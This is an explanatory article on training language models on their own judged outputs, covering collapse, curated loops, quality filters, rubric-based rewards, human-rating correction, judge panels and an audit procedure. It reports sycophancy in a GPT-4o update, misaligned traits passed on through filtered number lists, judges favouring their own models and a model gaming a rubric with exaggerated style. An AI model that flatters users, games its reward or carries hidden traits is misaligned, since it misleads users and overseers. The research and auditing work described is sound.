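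Kovač and colleagues found a similar pattern with tweets. When only a sixteenth of the text they added in each generation was AI-written, quality and diversity hardly changed over 20 generations. The losses grew with the share of AI text until it reached about half, then levelled off. They also depended on the subject matter. When one model trained on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text together, the qualities of the human text from one site had little effect on how the model's writing for another changed. A model's fiction could therefore deteriorate while its encyclopedia articles stayed good.

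Keeping old data in the training set does more to prevent collapse than to reduce bias. It preserves rare examples, but also any slant in the old data. It also doesn't correct a judge that consistently picks the more ornate of two new drafts.

Wang and colleagues compared how GPT-2's 9,216 neurons changed with the model's political lean and with the quality of its text. The weights of 3,243 neurons changed along with political lean, and those of 1,033 changed along with text quality. Wang and colleagues take the small overlap between the groups, 389 neurons, as a sign of separate mechanisms. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate mechanisms but is weak evidence for them.

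### What theory says about curated loops

Many image generators show users four pictures and let them pick one to enlarge. Some of the picks end up in public datasets, and future generators may train on them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when this process repeats.

They assume that people choose according to a hidden reward, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for more than two options, and that each new model reproduces the picks exactly. If people choose from a very large number of outputs, then

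new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(reward)

Suppose half of a model's essays are plain and half ornate, and readers choose the ornate one in 60% of pairs. Each round of training then raises the odds of an ornate essay by about half. After five rounds 88% of the essays are ornate, and after ten rounds 98% are, even though readers choose the plain essay in 40% of pairs.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward (strictly, the average of its exponential) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The reward rises quickly while outputs differ in reward and stops rising when they all get the same reward. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward the original model could reach.

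The theorem applies to whatever people or judges select for, whether or not it is quality. In the illustration at the start of this section, the reward is quality plus bias, so the loop would maximise their sum. An essay with slightly weaker arguments and much more ornament could receive the higher reward.

Mixing in unchanging data, such as human work or the first model's outputs, limits the drift. The average reward still ends up higher than at the start, but the model stays within a fixed distance of the unchanging data. When each output is selected from four candidates, the proof holds only if selected outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data. A loop with a larger share might still be stable.

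The researchers also ran ten rounds of training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures and a program kept 2,500, favouring those that an image classifier was most confident about. Although the program had no instruction to prefer any class, some classes became steadily more common and others rarer, apparently because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of picture. When the researchers mixed in real pictures, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

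People's tastes may also change as they see more AI output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory. If the model trains only on selected outputs, whichever type has an early advantage eventually takes over, so a small accident at the start can decide the outcome. If the model also trains on enough unchanging data, the system settles in the same state wherever it starts. Growing approval is therefore not proof of growing quality, since readers may have got used to what the model writes.

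### Filters that choose what a model reads

Judgements of quality affect a model before it writes anything. Developers collect far more web text than they want to use for pretraining, and many use a classifier to decide which pages to keep. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from trusted text that included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to. OpenAI was more likely to keep pages that resembled the trusted text.

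In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a copy of this filter and tested it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. It did not reliably score factual news sources above unreliable ones, or prize-winning books above others. The filter had learned to recognise a kind of writing that is more common among privileged students.

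Newer filters often learn from an AI model's scores. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced the collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on one school-style test and 57% on another, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on the unfiltered text.

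Those gains are real, but the tests measure much the same qualities that the filter selects for. They don't show what happened to the model's fiction or humour. Llama may rate an excellent comic story, diary or page in dialect as having little educational value.

The filter also keeps only about 9% of the text. With the spreads from the early round of the illustration, keeping the top 9% would raise average quality by 1.6 and average bias by 0.4, more than choosing the best of four does. Most of the pages are human-written, so this is not yet a model training on its own work. But as AI-written pages become more common on the web, a filter that underrates human writing as badly as the judge in the literature review study did could select AI text without anyone intending it. The image filters described earlier passed their raters' tastes on to image generators in a similar way.

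### Traits that a content filter can miss

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that removing every text that displays a bias may not stop a model from learning it. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

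Models passed on harmful traits in the same way. The researchers trained a model to misbehave, had it write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the filtered lists still sometimes gave violent or otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the numbers probably did not contain a hidden message that any reader could decode. This fits a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved. If two models start from the same weights, training one of them for a single small step on the other's outputs moves it towards the other, or at least not away, whatever the outputs are about.

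Self-training often meets this condition, because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it usually have the same origin. If the two are identical, there is no difference to pass on. But developers sometimes train a model through several stages and then use its outputs to train a fresh copy of the original, as DeepSeek did for R1. If the first model picked up a habit during those stages, such as flattering users, the new one could acquire it from essays that contain no flattery, which an AI judge would have no reason to reject even if it read them carefully.

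## What can tie self-generated training data to human judgement?

Nothing inside a self-training loop shows when its judge's standards have drifted from people's, so developers need outside evidence. The most plentiful source is experts' published writing. The last part of *Aligning Autoresearch* describes a training method that researchers at Meta based on such writing.

### A judge that preferred the AI version

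The Meta team took well-written computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had an AI model write a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then read the rest of the paper and chose between the two versions, which it saw once in each order. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges. They chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

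The team's test set had 52 sections, so the lower figure probably means 33 out of 52, which could just about be luck. When the judge used a rubric that an AI model had written for each paper, the AI version got the higher score every time.

These verdicts are mistakes only if the human sections were better, and the team did not have people compare the two. The team also used another AI model, Muse Spark 1.1, to pick the papers for the quality of their writing. Still, the experts who compared literature reviews clearly preferred human drafts that an AI judge had ranked near the bottom, so a similar mistake is plausible here.

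This may have happened because the rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section had to convey, so a section earned more points by covering more of them. The AI sections tended to become summaries of the whole paper. The human-written sections left out most of that material because it appeared elsewhere in the paper.

### Learning a rubric from expert text

The team's remedy is reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR). It starts with a page of instructions that a model follows to write a rubric for a given paper. The rubric has four to six weighted criteria, and a judge marks the human and AI sections from 0 to 10 on each. Another model, the optimiser, is given the marks and the judge's brief reasons, then rewrites the instructions to increase the human sections' lead over the AI sections. It is told to do this by rewarding real quality, not superficial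 signs of who wrote the text.

The team ran seven rounds of rewriting on eight papers and tested the results on five others. On those five, the average mark for human text rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the average mark for AI text fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The lower marks for AI text made up about three quarters of the combined change.

Next, the team trained Qwen3.5-27B as the writer, using a much larger Qwen model to mark its sections against the learned rubrics. Because training changes the writer's faults, the team learned a new rubric from the trained model's text and trained on both. In principle, this can continue until the optimiser can't find a rubric that scores the experts above the model. The team trained on two rounds of rubrics and kept a third for testing.

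The first learned rubric gives 35–40% of the marks for keeping to the section's purpose, 25–30% for choosing the right points, 15–20% for concision, and 10–15% for precise detail where it belongs. Including even a minor detail from another section limits the mark for keeping to the purpose to 5 out of 10, while leaving such details out loses no marks.

This corrects the old bias towards coverage, but some of the rules are debatable, and the abstracts of several papers discussed below would score badly under them. For example, an abstract loses marks for giving exact results, although many readers want them there.

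### How much the writing improved

GPT-5.6, which had not supplied the training reward, scored the results on a scale where the human text gets 10. For papers, the table shows each writer's lowest score across the three rubrics.

| Task in the Meta experiments | Before training | After training | Best other AI model | Blind human preference, trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 16 to 2 |
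| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 19 to 1 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | not tested |

Preferences of 16 to 2 and 19 to 1 are too lopsided to be luck. But the judges in both tests were the researchers, who knew what their method was meant to improve, though not which model had written each text. They also compared the trained model's texts only with the untrained model's, never with the human originals. The votes are good evidence that training greatly improved a mid-sized model, but not that the model writes as well as the experts.

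The gain on Wikipedia was small, and the team suspects that the judge used in training was too weak. The Wikipedia task also depends heavily on knowing facts about the subject, which a better rubric can't supply. Qwen3.5-27B was too weak to serve as its own judge in this method. When it applied the learned rubrics, it ranked AI text above expert text on both stories and Wikipedia sections.

### Is expert text a safe standard?

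RL-XAR assumes that the expert's text is better than the model's. To test this, the team sorted papers by writing quality. On the learned rubrics, the best-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's text, the middling ones 0.95 higher and the worst 0.37 higher, as expected if the rubrics measure quality. However, the quality ratings apparently came from an AI model too, so the result may only show that two AI assessments agree.

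The second round of rubrics gives more reason for doubt. The team designed them to expose the faults of the model trained on the first round. That model scored 7.0 on them, while the untrained model scored 10.4, so training on the first rubrics had introduced new faults. Eight of the ten AI writers in the final comparison also scored higher than the human authors on the second rubrics. A learned rubric can evidently distinguish expert text from one model's text without being a good measure of quality in general.

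This method may also reward superficial features of human writing. The rubrics for stories were learned from out-of-copyright novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. The trained model used 1.4 semicolons per 100 words, compared with 0.9 in the human passages and 0.15 before training. Its sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the human passages and 13 before training. The model seems to have learned an exaggerated version of an older style.

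A simple program corrected much of this. It compared 12 features of each passage, such as sentence length and punctuation, with those of the human passage, and reduced the reward when they differed too much. Sentence length fell to 20 words and semicolon use to 0.9 per 100 words. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the AI judge had scored the exaggerated style as highly as the more natural one.

RL-XAR also can't identify work that is better than the experts'. If a model wrote a better abstract than they did, the optimiser would treat its higher mark as an error and look for criteria that reversed it. The trained model's score of 11.3 on the first rubrics means only that it met those criteria more fully than the human authors did. To find out whether it wrote better than they did, the team would need readers to compare its sections with the originals. Adding some mediocre human writing and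 some excellent AI writing would also help, because a rubric that still scored the human texts higher would be detecting authorship rather than quality.

The method needs no new human verdicts, which is a great advantage, but someone has to choose the experts. Fame would be a poor guide in political analysis, because Tetlock found that experts popular with the media tended to make less accurate forecasts.

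### Fresh human ratings

New ratings from people can show whether they like what the model is writing now, which published text can't. They may also reveal faults that never appear in experts' writing. People can't rate every draft in training, but a small number of ratings can correct an AI judge.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many this takes. The AI judge rates every essay, and people rate a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate of the average human rating is

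average AI rating + average difference between human and AI ratings in the sample

If the judge gives 2,000 essays an average of 7.4, and people rate a sample of them 0.9 lower on average than the judge did, the estimated human average for all 2,000 is 6.5. The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the sample is random, but a poor judge makes the estimate less precise.

Suppose that n* ratings would be enough if only people rated the essays. With N AI ratings as well, Kim's formula rearranges to

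human ratings needed = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

where R² is the squared correlation between human and AI ratings. If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, then 2,000 AI ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed to 65. Adding more AI ratings could never bring it below 60. An R² of 0.7 also requires a correlation of 0.84, which is high for judgements of writing. If the correlation is 0.5, the minimum is 150.

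Self-judging faces a stricter limit. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, AI verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. The developer of the strongest model therefore needs the most help from people, because no better judge is available.

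### Panels of unrelated judges

A panel of AI judges needs no new human work. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families judged better than a single large model, with less bias towards the judges' own model families and at less than a seventh of the cost.

Mixing model families on a judging panel helps because each family tends to favour its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models. Compared with judges from other families, judges favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the make-up of the panel changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons.

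But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the value of a panel as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. He had nine judges from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges he added, the panel could never be worth more than about 2.6.

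All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel was no better than its best member on this task and worse on two others. This is consistent with Verga and colleagues' result, since a panel can beat one particular large model without beating its own best judge.

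Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries where a single Qwen3 model cast every vote. At a correlation of 0.95, ten votes carry as much information as 1.05 independent votes.

Developers can improve a panel of AI judges by choosing judges that make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, replaced up to two strong members of small panels with weaker models whose errors overlapped less. Their measure of panel diversity rose by between 25% and 56%, and accuracy rose slightly.

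These studies mostly used short classification tasks, so the numbers for essays and stories may be different.

### Predicting a real author's next chapter

Another kind of reward uses expert text instead of a judge's opinion. A plan for a chapter earns a reward if it makes the chapter the author wrote easier to predict. This is similar to rewarding forecasts based on outcomes, with the real chapter as the outcome.

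Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, tested this on 30 novels published in or after 2024, which their models were unlikely to have read. A small model received a summary of the story so far, descriptions of the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasoned about them and wrote a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model measured the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan, and the improvement was

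improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100%

If the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward was 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 for one between 1% and 2%, and 1 for anything larger, so this plan would earn 0.9.

The frozen copy then wrote a chapter from each plan, and people who worked in creative writing compared the results. They had an estimated 76.5% chance of preferring chapters based on the trained planner's plans to chapters written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring them to chapters based on an untrained planner's plans. Each figure comes from only about 20 judgements, so the second could easily be due to chance. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in prediction correlated at just 0.33 with readers' preferences. In early trials, readers almost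 always preferred the real chapters to the model's.

This reward has an advantage over an AI judge: the planner can't earn it through flattery or polish, because the real chapter stays the same whatever the plan contains. The method is cheap because it needs no ratings, but it does need good books that the model has not memorised. It also has an artistic drawback. If the author kills the detective in chapter 12, a plan that keeps her alive gets little or no reward, even if it would make a better book.

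### Readers' reactions

Companies with popular chatbots can also learn from their users, who supply far more judgements than any group of paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Over ten updates to a chatbot, the predicted rate correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. The paper advises against using the score alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

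In the same spring, an update to GPT-4o showed how such a reward can go wrong. The update, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

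Before release, the update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

The trial could not have corrected the training reward, because both measured whether users liked the answers. Users also give a thumbs-up before they know whether the advice was good. Readers of political analysis may never find out whether it was good, and many will rate an essay highly because it agrees with them.

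### Writing for more than one audience

Even when ratings are accurate, developers still have to choose whose taste a model should follow. As in the earlier example of plain and ornate essays, if 60% of readers prefer one style and 40% prefer the other, repeated training on their choices can produce a model that writes almost entirely in the majority's style, although neither group is mistaken. In political writing, the same process could favour the values of whichever side supplied more raters.

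After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

To train for several audiences, a developer would record who gave each verdict. The reward model would take a description of the audience as input along with the essay, so the same essay could score 8 with one group and 4 with another. Each training request would name an audience, and the reward would be the score predicted for that audience. When a user doesn't say what they want, the trained model would still need a default, or it could ask.

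Splitting the data this way may do less harm than it seems. By Aouad and colleagues' formula for the value of more comparisons, dividing 100,000 comparisons equally among four audiences reduces each audience's best possible gain by only about 6%. Readers within a group may also agree with each other more, which would make their verdicts easier to learn from. The bigger problem is that small groups may supply too few verdicts to train on.

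Simulated readers might help. In another part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, the Meta team simulated software developers who use coding assistants by building profiles of 189 real users and expanding them to 1,000, with a minimum number for each rare type. Someone could simulate readers the same way, but would have to check them against real ones, because Li and colleagues found that 32 AI judges together reproduced the spread of human answers only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

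Political analysis written for a particular audience can easily end up telling readers what they want to hear. A reasonable rule is to let the audience affect the vocabulary, the background and which values the essay weighs, but not the facts or the probabilities. A developer could test this by asking for the analysis of the coalition crisis once for Liberal voters and once for their opponents. If one version gives an 80% chance of an election and the other 60%, the model is adjusting its forecast to suit its readers.

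### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better 600-word essays about elections. In each round, the model writes four drafts per question, an AI judge picks the best one, and the model trains on the chosen drafts. The numbers below are invented, but the calculations show what an audit would require.

Before training starts, the developer sets aside 2,000 questions. After each round, the new version and the last accepted version both answer all of them. A judge that is not used in training and comes from another model family compares each pair of essays in both orders, with no labels showing which version wrote which.

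Human raters who had no part in writing the rubric then compare a random sample of the pairs. If they agree with the outside judge 80% of the time and each version wins about half the pairs, the correlation between their verdicts and the judge's is 0.6, and R² is 0.36. By Kim's formula, 133 human verdicts give an estimate as precise as 200 would without the judge, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Reading 133 pairs at six minutes each takes around 13 hours per round.

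To measure diversity, the model writes eight essays on each of 50 questions. A program calculates the share of each essay's three-word phrases that appear in none of the other seven, and reports the average as a percentage of the starting model's average. The essays need to be compared with each other because a count within each text misses repetition across texts. Gurung and Lapata counted the different words within each chapter, which exposed one very repetitive model but would not expose a model that gave every story the same opening. Someone should also read a few sets of eight, since the essays can differ in wording and still all give the same explanation, such as low turnout.

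The developer writes down the stopping rule in advance. A round passes only if people prefer the new version more than 57% of the time, diversity is at least 85% of its starting value, and raters find no serious new fault. If a round fails, training stops and the developer goes back to the last accepted version.

| Round | New version's win rate, training judge (%) | Win rate, outside judge (%) | Win rate, people (%) | Diversity (% of start) | Decision |
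|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 63 | 61 | 97 | Continue |
| 2 | 65 | 61 | 58 | 92 | Continue |
| 3 | 66 | 59 | 51 | 83 | Stop, return to round 2 |

The training judge's scores show the same progress in every round. The outside judge's scores are more cautious but would still have led to approval of round 3. Only the human verdicts and the diversity measure show that the model has stopped improving and started to repeat itself.

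The rule will sometimes stop training too early. If people really prefer a new version 58% of the time, the measured figure will be 57% or below in about two rounds out of five with a sample this size. More raters would reduce that risk. The rule can also accept a version that is no better, especially if the developer keeps adjusting a failed round until it passes. If 20 variants are no better than the accepted version, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the human test by luck. The developer would then be selecting variants that benefit from the audit's errors, much as best-of-N selects outputs that benefit from a judge's errors.

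Some faults, such as invented facts, require counting the essays that contain them instead of comparing essays. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes measuring the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set, then accounting for those rates in a test that limits the risk of a false result. Suppose the outside judge catches 80% of essays with an invented fact and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 12% of all essays, the true share is about (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9%.

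The developer has to remeasure those error rates after every round, because training can favour inventions that AI judges tend to miss. If the judge's catch rate fell to 40% while the true share of essays with inventions stayed at 9%, it would flag only 8% of the essays, and the model would appear to have become more accurate.

An overall win rate can also hide disagreement between groups of readers. If the essays should satisfy supporters of both main parties, the developer needs about 133 verdicts from each party's supporters to measure both groups equally well. Every few rounds, the raters should compare the model's essays with ones by good human analysts, because each version can beat the previous one and still be far from expert work.

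After round 3 fails, the developer can sensibly use the raters' comments to improve the rubric. But the questions and verdicts behind those comments then become training data, so the next audit needs new questions and, ideally, new raters.
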